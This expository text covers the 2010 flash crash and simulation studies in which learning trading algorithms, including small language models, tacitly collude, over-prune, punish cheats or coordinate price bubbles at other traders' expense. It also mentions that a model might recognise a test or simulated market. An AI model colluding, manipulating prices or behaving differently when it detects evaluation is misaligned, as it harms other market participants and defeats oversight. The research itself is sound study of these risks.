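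Modern markets match buyers and sellers through an *order book*, a list of the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at each price. A trader who sells immediately gets the highest offers to buy first, then lower ones, so a large sale lowers the price if few offers are waiting. *Market makers* keep offers to buy and to sell in the book and earn the small gap between the two prices. In *high-frequency trading*, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. A market is *liquid* if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much, and it stays liquid only while enough traders leave their offers in the book.

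### From the first sale to the pause

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $55,000 that day. Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of outstanding buy orders for the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, published a joint report on the crash in October 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary.

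At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

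High-frequency firms, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs were among the first buyers of the E-mini contracts. The arbitrageurs sold the equivalent shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. The high-frequency firms built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, as the price fell by about 3%. After that they traded largely with one another, which the regulators liken to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. In those seconds the price dropped another 1.7%, and outstanding offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

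At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares had yet to reach their lowest prices. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically after the sudden falls, and while staff checked whether the prices were real, some firms withdrew from the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price then met *stub quotes*, absurdly low offers to buy that market makers post only because they have to quote some price at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

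### A volume target that feeds on itself

A program that sells a fixed share of the volume slows down when the market is quiet, which seems cautious, but its own sales also count as volume, as does any further trading they set off. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the result as a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume made the program sell faster.

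Suppose that the market would trade $V_0$ contracts a minute without the program, and that each contract the program sells leads other traders to trade $h$ more, for instance by passing it from one fast firm to the next. If the program sells $S$ contracts a minute, total volume is $V_0 + (1+h)S$. Setting $S$ equal to 9% of that total gives

$$S = \frac{0.09\,V_0}{1 - 0.09\,(1+h)}$$

The following figures are an illustration with $V_0$ = 10,000, not an estimate of what happened on the day.

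| Further trades per contract sold ($h$) | Program's sales per minute | Total volume per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 10,989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,957 | 21,739 | 38 minutes |
| 9 | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8 minutes |

The program sells exactly 9% of the volume in every row. Raising $h$ from 5 to 9 makes it sell more than four times as fast, because the denominator gets close to zero. If $h$ is above about 10.1, there is no steady rate, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left.

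The program also takes time to speed up, because it responds to the previous minute's trading volume. With $h$ = 9, it would sell 900 contracts in the first minute and 1,710 in the second, and would pass half of its final rate in the seventh. Every 1,000 contracts that fast firms trade among themselves add 90 to the program's sales in the next minute, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. A minimum price or a fixed timetable would have stopped this feedback.

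### The exchange's objections

The day the regulators published their findings, the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the mutual fund company had made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it had sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but the regulators' figures support the second objection. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes afterwards, at around 7,000 a minute, while the price rose.

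The program's speed therefore can't explain the fall by itself. After the pause, other people were willing to buy more.

The first objection is less damaging, because a program that bases its selling on the previous minute's volume falls behind when trading accelerates. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute is only 4.5% of the later one. The program's sales were also large compared with the shortage of buyers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors building up lasting positions, net sellers sold over 80,000 contracts and net buyers bought only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, buying would have slightly exceeded selling if everyone else had behaved the same way. They probably would not have, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the program played no part in the crash.

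Another explanation is that arbitrage between the futures and share markets broke down, leaving the seller to rely on the buyers who remained in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence for this in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Aldrich and colleagues quote Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate that the breakdown happened about a minute before the pause.

### How the high-frequency traders behaved

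*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade, including which account made it, to compare 6 May with the three days before. From more than 15,000 accounts, the paper selects those that traded actively but kept their holdings small. It classifies the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers.

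The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Both amounts are small compared with an order for 75,000. On the day of the crash, the 16 high-frequency accounts took part in 29% of trading but absorbed very little of the imbalance.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the traders had changed their behaviour by relating the change in each group's holdings every second to price changes in that second and the previous 20 seconds. While the price was falling, this relationship was almost the same for high-frequency traders as on the previous days, but it changed significantly for market makers.

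On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, whereas a traditional market maker buys when others want to sell. They made 34% of all purchases in which a buyer accepted the lowest selling offer, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before that price rose and 15% in the first 100 after it rose. They sold in much the same pattern when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as taking outdated offers from slower traders just before the price moves.

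The most active programs seem to have followed the same rules during the crash as on the days before it, so they didn't have to learn anything that afternoon. The rules had a different effect because there was a large seller and a shortage of buyers. The trading record can't rule out earlier learning, since firms may have tuned their programs on past profits, which would be an outer loop. Aldrich and colleagues point out that outside analysts have no access to the programs' specifications.

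Programs can also make a crash worse without changing their behaviour. *HFTs and Flash Events* (Laly, 2019) describes a study by Bellia and colleagues of 65 flash crashes in French shares during 2013. High-frequency traders triggered about 70% of them, sold more as the crashes went on and kept selling during the recoveries.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that bears more directly on whether learning is needed. It has two high-frequency traders with similar strategies and a third trader, representing everyone else, who trades or posts offers with fixed probabilities. Large sell orders can produce a flash crash without any news, and the danger grows with the ratio of liquidity-consuming fast traders to ordinary investors. The simulation can't establish that the real crash happened this way, but it shows that fixed rules are enough, in principle, to produce a flash crash.

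The mutual fund company's program would also fail the test of agency-like behaviour. Nobody trained it on the results of its sales, and it would have gone on selling 9% of trading volume whatever those sales did to the price. Its owners wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, but a crash made that more expensive.

### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, was trying to move the price that day. He used *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

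In a civil complaint, the CFTC (2015) described how Sarao had a software company modify an ordinary trading platform. The program placed four to six huge sell orders a few price steps above the lowest sell offer and moved them whenever the market moved, so that other traders could see them but almost never trade with them. On 6 May, Sarao ran it from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, at first with orders for 3,000 contracts and later for 3,600. These made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. The E-mini fell 3.61% over that period.

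When it announced the charges, the CFTC (2015) alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he also admitted in the civil case that he had manipulated the price on 6 May and helped to create an extreme imbalance in the order book. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day, but those orders led to trades of only 81 contracts. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the lenient sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" with the government.

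His guilt does not show how much he contributed to the crash. He cancelled his large sell orders at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began, and cancelling them should have eased the downward pressure on the price. The CFTC alleged that he had used the program on at least 442 trading days. Two days before the crash, he switched it on 31 times and made $876,823, but the market did not collapse.

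Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such orders, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, at Sarao's preferred distance from the market, lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If this effect had recurred every five seconds for the whole 143 minutes, and had been 1.5 times as large because his orders reached 3,600 contracts, it would have added up to about 35 basis points, a tenth of the fall in that period.

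An average over mostly calmer days could understate the effect in a nervous market with few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may have been monitoring imbalances deep in the order book, and that nobody can now disprove this. Still, they consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. In May 2010, CME Group's chairman told Congress that the exchange's review of the day had found no evidence of improper trading. Sarao's later admissions contradict that finding.

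If Sarao did contribute, the crash resulted partly from goal-directed behaviour. But he was aiming for small dips that he could profit from. He also specified the spoofing method himself in emails to the software company, so the program did not discover it through its own profits.

### How much trading triggers itself

In the volume-target example, trades cause more trades. Researchers estimate how common this is in real markets with a *Hawkes process*, a model that is also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It gives the rate of events at time $t$ as

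$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i)$$

Here $\mu$ is the background rate of events caused by news and other outside factors. Each past event, at time $t_i$, raises the event rate by an amount $\phi$ that fades over time. The area under $\phi$ is the *branching ratio* $n$, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. When $n$ is below 1, it is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered, and each background event leads on average to $1/(1-n)$ events, including itself.

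The volume-target example has the same structure, with $n = 0.09(1+h)$. The value of $n$ is 0.09, 0.54 and 0.90 for the three rows of the table. In the last row, nine in ten contracts change hands only because of earlier trades.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the model to changes in the E-mini's price. They estimated that the share of these changes triggered by earlier ones rose from about 30% in 1998 to over 70% from 2007 onwards, and concluded that growth in trading volume did not explain the rise. They attributed variation in this share to the evolution of trading algorithms. If they are right, automation has moved the market closer to the point where activity sustains itself.

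The estimate depends heavily on how quickly $\phi$ fades. Filimonov and Sornette assumed a rapid, exponential decline, which misses any slower triggering. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud allowed $\phi$ to fade much more slowly and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. On that reading, markets have always been near the critical point, and automation has mainly made reactions faster.

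Outside causes can also pass for self-excitation. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, describes a simpler estimator by Hardiman and Bouchaud that avoids choosing a shape for $\phi$. It needs only the mean $m$ and the variance $v$ of the number of events in long stretches of time:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{m/v}$$

If trades arrive independently at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and the estimate is 0. Now suppose trades still arrive independently, but news makes half of the periods busy, averaging 300 trades, and leaves the other half quiet, averaging 100. The overall mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, so the estimate is 0.86. This would mean that earlier trades triggered 86% of trades, when the true figure is zero.

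Researchers can reduce this error by allowing the background rate to vary, but they then have to decide which bursts of activity came from outside the market. Even a perfect estimate would provide no evidence about learning, because the model represents only events, not traders.

### Later flash events

Similar episodes have occurred in other large markets. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and rebounded within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so prices had briefly surged. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this as a reason to think such events may be a normal feature of automated markets. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar within minutes, early in the Asian trading day when few dealers were active, and then regained much of the loss.

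The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 began when President Trump threatened to impose much higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Forced sales then made it worse. Someone who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price, which brings the next borrower to the limit. Exchanges closed about $19 billion of such positions in a day.

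The feedback in this loop came through the price, whereas the mutual fund company's program responded to volume. In both cases, people had written the rule in advance, and it kept operating when its effects became harmful. Bubbles in simulated markets where traders learn, rather than follow fixed rules, need a separate explanation.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* suspends trading after a sudden price move. The one that stopped the E-mini responds to chains of *stop orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When many are waiting, each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points. For the next five seconds, traders can place, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then sets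 the opening price, as at the start of a trading day.

Both the regulators and CME Group say this pause ended the fall by giving buyers time to return. It can't have worked by slowing the mutual fund company's program, which sold faster afterwards. The timing supports their view, but this is a single event, and something else changed at almost the same time.

Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, had been reaching the market later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data and returned when the labels appeared. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause.

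The pause also left the markets disconnected. Before it, offers for SPY on Nasdaq responded to price changes in Chicago within about eight milliseconds. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response in the eight minutes afterwards. For around three of those minutes, SPY and the E-mini differed, at times by five index points or more, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close at once. Accenture's fall to one cent also came after the E-mini had started to recover.

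The trading firms' private pauses had the opposite effect to the exchange's pause. When a firm stops its own program, other people's sell orders keep arriving and there is one fewer potential buyer, whereas an exchange that stops everyone gives buyers a chance to place orders before the next trade.

Circuit breakers for the whole US market already existed in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger them. The SEC soon approved a trial of breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes on all US exchanges whenever its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The trial covered the S&P 500 companies from June and about 1,000 large companies from September.

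A breaker can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, because people who expect a halt may rush to sell before it. China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the system. Many observers blamed the rush to sell, although worries about the Chinese currency were also driving prices down.

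The American trial began in stages, which allows a somewhat better comparison. From June to September 2010, the largest companies' shares had circuit breakers and slightly smaller companies' shares did not. But the two groups differ in how actively people trade them, which also affects the risk of a crash. Regulators could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning different limits to similar shares, then comparing how far prices fell and how quickly buyers came back.

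## Trading algorithms that learn to collude and to inflate prices

Unlike the programs behind the flash crash, which followed rules written by people, a trading program that learns from its own profits could find a harmful strategy by itself. Economists have worried most about *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Almost all the evidence that trading algorithms can learn to collude this way comes from simulations.

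### A market with two informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a new asset trades in each period and pays out its true value at the end of that period, like an option about to expire. A few speculators know the true value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Contrarians (called "information-insensitive" investors in the paper) ignore the news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them, and sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the true value.

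Suppose an asset usually worth $100 is really worth $124. Two speculators, A and B, trade it, and each share they buy raises the price by $1.

| Orders | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 8 shares each | $116 | $64 | $64 |
| Cartel: 6 shares each | $112 | $72 | $72 |
| A cheats: 9 shares against 6 | $115 | $81 | $54 |

When each speculator orders 8 shares, neither can gain by changing its own order alone, so this is the competitive (Nash) equilibrium. In a cartel, each would order 6 shares and earn 12.5% more, but either could then gain at the other's expense by ordering 9. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where average profits fall on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the cartel level).

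### One step of Q-learning

Dou and colleagues let Q-learning programs play the speculators. Each program keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,x)$, the long-run profit it expects from placing order $x$ in situation $s$. After each trade it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate in that situation, discounted by $\gamma$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the latest result gets.

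Take $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.95, the values in the paper, and suppose that every period looks like the one in the table. Two speculators that always buy 6 shares earn $72 a period, which is worth 72/(1 − 0.95) = 1,440 in the long run. Now one of them tries 9 shares and earns $81. If both then trade at the competitive level for two periods, earning $64 each time, the new situation is worth only about 1,424. If the program's old estimate for 9 shares was 1,500, the new one is

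$$0.99 \times 1{,}500 + 0.01 \times (81 + 0.95 \times 1{,}424) \approx 1{,}499.3$$

The program would switch to 6 shares only after repeating this experience about 236 times, when the estimate would fall below 1,440. If the rival did not react, 9 shares would be worth 81 + 0.95 × 1,440 = 1,449, so cheating would be more profitable.

In the simulation, a situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible true values and 15 order sizes, each program has 46,500 entries to learn. At first it chooses orders at random, and it does so less and less often as training goes on. It has no information about its rivals or how its profits arise.

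### Price triggers in a quiet market

When there is little noise trading and there are many contrarians, the last price is a good indicator of how aggressively the speculators traded. The programs then learn a *price-trigger strategy*, in which they trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately with the true value, and aggressively after a larger move. Economists described this strategy for human cartels in the 1980s.

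The programs learn to collude without reasoning about rivals. Early in training, when the other programs' orders are random, aggressive orders earn the most. As random choices become rarer, all the programs trade aggressively against one another, profits fall, and the programs lower their estimates of what aggressive orders earn. Through the remaining random choices, they then learn that cautious orders do better after a moderate price move. When they all trade cautiously, the price again moves moderately, so they face the same situation and raise their estimates for cautious orders further. After a large move, aggressive trading is still the best choice, and it serves as the punishment.

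With two speculators, this raised the collusion measure to about 0.75, with profits about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues then disturbed the trained programs with an unexpected noise order. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, strongest in the next period and weaker in the one after. When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more in that period, but in the next both speculators traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

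Collusion also grew stronger when Dou and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected if the threat of later punishment sustains it. In the worked example, two periods of punishment outweigh the gain from cheating only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.67.

The most informative experiment trained the programs without showing them the last price, and the collusive profit disappeared. This is close to the test of agency-like behaviour, because a speculator's order could no longer influence how its rival traded next. But removing the price also shrinks each program's table to a thirty-first of its size. Smaller tables are easier to learn, and better learning alone might have moved profits towards the competitive level. Giving the programs the last price from a separate copy of the market would remove the same influence without changing the table's size.

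### Over-pruning in a noisy market

As noise trading increases, the last price is a weaker signal of the speculators' orders, and the price triggers stop working. Collusive profits shrink at first, then grow again with still more noise because the programs start to trade cautiously for a different reason.

In the earlier example, a speculator can buy 9 or 6 shares while its rival buys 6. If we ignore later periods and add noise traders who push the price up or down by $40 with equal probability, 9 shares still earn $81 on average and 6 shares earn $72. But when the noise pushes the price up, 9 shares lose $279. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such loss lowers the program's estimate for 9 shares from $81 to $45, so it switches to 6. The estimate for 9 shares then stays at $45 unless the program later tries 9 shares at random. A bad period for 6 shares lowers that estimate only from $72 to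 $48, which is still above $45, so the program keeps buying 6.

The effect of good luck, by contrast, fades. If the noise pushes the price down, 9 shares earn $441 and the estimate jumps to 117. The program then keeps buying 9 shares, and further results bring the estimate back towards 81. But an estimate that is too low can persist, because the program stops placing that order and gets no further results to correct it. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs discard too many of them, which Dou and colleagues call *over-pruning*.

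A lower learning rate helps, because at 0.01 the program would need three bad periods in a row to switch. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that collusive profits in noisy markets rise with the learning rate, which fits this explanation.

These programs do not punish their rivals. When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more, its rival kept trading as before, and changing $\gamma$ made little difference to profits. The programs benefit from each other's caution, but they did not learn it because of its effect on the rival, so it fails the test of agency-like behaviour. The Q-learner that Krueger and colleagues studied in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperated because of a faulty estimate, but its error depended on the effect of its own last move.

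Over-pruning also dominates when there are few contrarians, even if noise trading is light. The market maker then focuses on inferring the true value from the orders it receives. Speculators have to trade in small amounts to avoid revealing their information, so the price mostly reflects noise and they can't use it to detect cheating.

### Who pays for the extra profit

The market maker roughly breaks even in every case, so the speculators' profits come from the other traders. The amounts below are per-period averages with two speculators.

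| Market | Each speculator | Contrarians | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many contrarians, little noise | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many contrarians, much noise | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many contrarians, extreme noise | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few contrarians | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses would occur under competition too, because the speculators always know more than the people they trade with. Collusion adds roughly a tenth to the losses.

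Collusion also makes prices less useful to everyone else. In the share example, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way from $100 to the true value of $124, while a cartel moves it only halfway, so the pricing error grows from $8 to $12. Across the simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, however the collusion arose. Adding competitors reduced collusion. Dou and colleagues tried up to nine speculators, and in quiet markets the measure of collusion fell steadily as the number rose from four.

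### Planning a bubble

In that market each asset lasts for one period, so nobody can inflate its price today and sell tomorrow. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators can build up a position and unwind it later. The follow-up's market also includes trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price but have limited means.

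The speculators also learn differently. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes ordinary Q-learning as "reactive" because it only responds to past outcomes. The new programs have a planning module that helps them anticipate how today's orders will change later situations. Buying above the true value looks like a mistake at first, and it makes money only when trend followers buy the shares at a higher price. A reactive learner has to go through that whole sequence many times before it credits the first purchases with the final profit, while a planner can estimate the profit in advance.

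In Goldstein's example, the true value of an asset rises and the planning programs buy together until the price exceeds that value. They then sell as the price falls back, profiting at the trend followers' expense. Neither competitive speculators nor reactive Q-learners produce this pattern. According to Dou, the programs can also drive a price too low.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than trading cautiously. Suppose two speculators each hold 10 shares that they bought at $112, the true value is $110, and trend followers have pushed the price to $125. If the speculators sell together at an average of $119, each makes $70. If one sells early at $123, it makes $110, and the other gets perhaps $114 a share and makes $20. The temptation to break the plan is therefore greatest when the bubble is largest. Dou also points out that a speculator that deviates is hard to punish if no large bubble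 forms. The programs overcame both obstacles with "compounded" price triggers, a more elaborate version of the rule in the earlier paper, again without communicating.

The programs settled on creating bubbles when trend following was strong. This suggests that they had learned to use their influence on trend followers, and retraining them among investors who ignore past prices would test that explanation directly. The result may depend on how long trend followers persist despite losing money, since real ones might change their strategy or run out of funds. In slides for a central banking conference, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of such a bubble as a "crash-like reversal". Unlike the crash of 2010, this reversal would benefit the programs that caused it.

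### Two programs selling the same shares

Traders can also collude without private information. In an *execution game*, two programs must each sell a block of the same shares by a deadline, and every sale lowers the price for both. Together they lose the least money by selling at an even pace. But each can make more by selling a little sooner, before the other's sales have lowered the price.

The table shows a two-period version in which each program sells 100 shares. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.002 in the same period and by $0.001 afterwards, under the price rule from *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026). The cost is the money lost compared with selling everything at the starting price.

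| Shares sold in the first period | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 each (cooperative) | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 55.6 each (competitive) | $25.19 | $25.19 |
| A sells 58.3, B sells 50 | $24.79 | $25.42 |

Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, used deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, to train two programs on a ten-period game with a similar price rule. The programs ended up far from the competitive schedule and close to the cooperative one, even when the market was more or less volatile than in training. However, the programs explored by drawing random orders from a range centred on a roughly even pace of selling. That is also the cooperative schedule, so this may have helped them find it.

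Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of programs with another deep-learning method, proximal policy optimisation, and gave them a memory of prices and their own trades within each sale. In all ten pairs, both programs had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though higher costs than under full cooperation. The researchers also checked that the programs had tried orders above and below the competitive ones during training. In an earlier paper, they found that programs with such a memory beat the competitive outcome more often and more persistently than programs without one.

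### Forcing a program to cheat

Koulouris and Campajola tested whether anything deterred the programs from deviating, which low costs or high profits can't show. They first trained a new program against the average learned schedule to find a profitable deviation. They then forced one program in each original pair to copy the first trade of that deviation. The other program responded by selling faster in the second to fifth periods, which lowered the price while the deviating program still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, the deviating program lost more from this response than it would have gained without it.

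Responding cost the punisher nothing on average, but some similar schedules would have earned it more and hurt the cheat less. Koulouris and Campajola take this as evidence that the punishment was learned. It could also be an ordinary error, because a program gets little practice at responding to deviations that have become rare.

They also report that similar deviations became more common until about episode 18,000 of the 40,000 training episodes and then declined, as they would if punishment had started to deter them. But the training method reduced random exploration over the first 30,000 episodes, which could produce the same decline. The market was also almost free of noise. Selling one extra share moved the price a million times as much as chance typically did in a period, so cheating was very easy to detect.

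In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also published in October 2026, Tran and Yu present a broader test. They copy a running market, including all its future random draws, force one agent in the copy to cheat, and compare how that agent's rival behaves in the two versions.

In Tran and Yu's trading market, Q-learners closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading. When one cheated, its rivals never reacted, and it gained an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit. Myopic Q-learners, which ignore future profits and so can't be deterred by punishment, traded even more cautiously than a cartel would. This caution disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the estimates for orders the program had not placed, which is consistent with over-pruning having caused it. With much less noise, rivals reacted somewhat to cheating, but it was still profitable.

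This is good independent evidence for over-pruning. It does not count against the price triggers, because Tran and Yu's market has no contrarians, and Dou and colleagues also find no price triggers in markets without them.

### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning. In one trading market, two copies of the same model learned to set their order size equal to the asset value given in the prompt. They earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel, but the profit came from a fixed habit that happened to suit the market. Neither copy reacted when the other cheated, a copy trading alone placed the same orders, and a myopic version learned the same habit. In a market with half as much noise, the same rule would look far more aggressive than competitive trading, by Tran and Yu's formula.

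In a second game, where two firms set prices for similar products, they trained models against different scripted rivals. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high, but two copies of that model did not react to each other's price cuts, so a 10% cut was profitable. A model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this model made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and very small cuts were still profitable. Both kinds of pair charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told them apart.

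A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival, but the models tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a price cut, and never learned to use it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten replies, the main model learned the strategy in every run. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it without this help in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience.

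Among models without such training, no trader punished cheating unless prompted to. GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level. In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 matched a rival's cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out.

These results cover cheating that lasts one period, two simplified markets, and trained models of at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models trained for longer might try strategies that these models did not.

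### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say from the start that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" for cases without an agreement, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary. But economists also disagree about what the term covers. Tran and Yu, like many others, require that rivals punish whoever deviates. Dou and colleagues require only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Over-pruning therefore counts as collusion under Dou and colleagues' definition but not under Tran and Yu's.

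The harder objection is that even apparent punishment may be an artefact of how the programs learn. Lillo and Macrì review several papers with this explanation. In one, high prices and retaliation both result from programs exploring at the same time and learning slowly, and neither causes the other. High prices appear even when the programs have no memory or ignore the future. If this explanation is right, a forced-cheat test can detect real retaliation that does not help sustain the profits. Removing the last price, as Dou and colleagues did, answers this objection better than another shock to the market would, although the change in table size leaves some doubt.

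More sophisticated algorithms may also collude less. Lillo and Macrì describe work in which simple Q-learners end up cooperating because they explore too little, while more sophisticated algorithms do not. Tran and Yu cite deep-learning agents that set prices closer to the competitive level. But in the execution games, deep-learning programs did better than the competitive outcome, which is evidence against this. The amount of noise and what the programs can remember seem to matter at least as much as sophistication.

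In the main simulations, all the speculators also use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but is not essential. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they argue that firms would choose similarly basic algorithms anyway, because a firm that upgraded would prompt its rivals to upgrade too, and everyone's profits would shrink. But each firm would still gain by upgrading first, so this argument assumes the kind of restraint that the research is trying to explain.

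### From the simulator to the market

Goldstein argues that we can learn a good deal about real markets from such experiments. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents can't tell that they are in one. This is correct for a Q-learning program, which picks its actions from a table of numbers and has no way to adjust them because it is being observed. The assumption is less safe for language models. Krueger worried that a capable model might recognise a published test, and a trading model might likewise recognise a simulated market.

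Even for simple programs, the argument covers only one way an experiment can mislead. Another is that the simulated market may differ from the real one in ways that matter. Removing the contrarians or adding noise is enough to replace price triggers with over-pruning, and nobody knows which of these simulated markets is closest to a real one such as the market for short-dated options. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and want future versions to use market data.

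Training time is another difficulty, because the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. At one period per second of the American trading day, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000. Faster trading would shorten this, but each period in the model ends with the asset paying out its true value. If that happened once per trading day, even 20 million periods would take nearly 80,000 years.

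Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, which solves the problem of speed. But the speculators in the paper learned together, and each adapted to the other's behavior. A real firm cannot put its rival's private algorithm into its simulator, so two programs trained apart might not respond to the same triggers. Pairing speculators from different training runs would show how much of the collusion persists without joint training.

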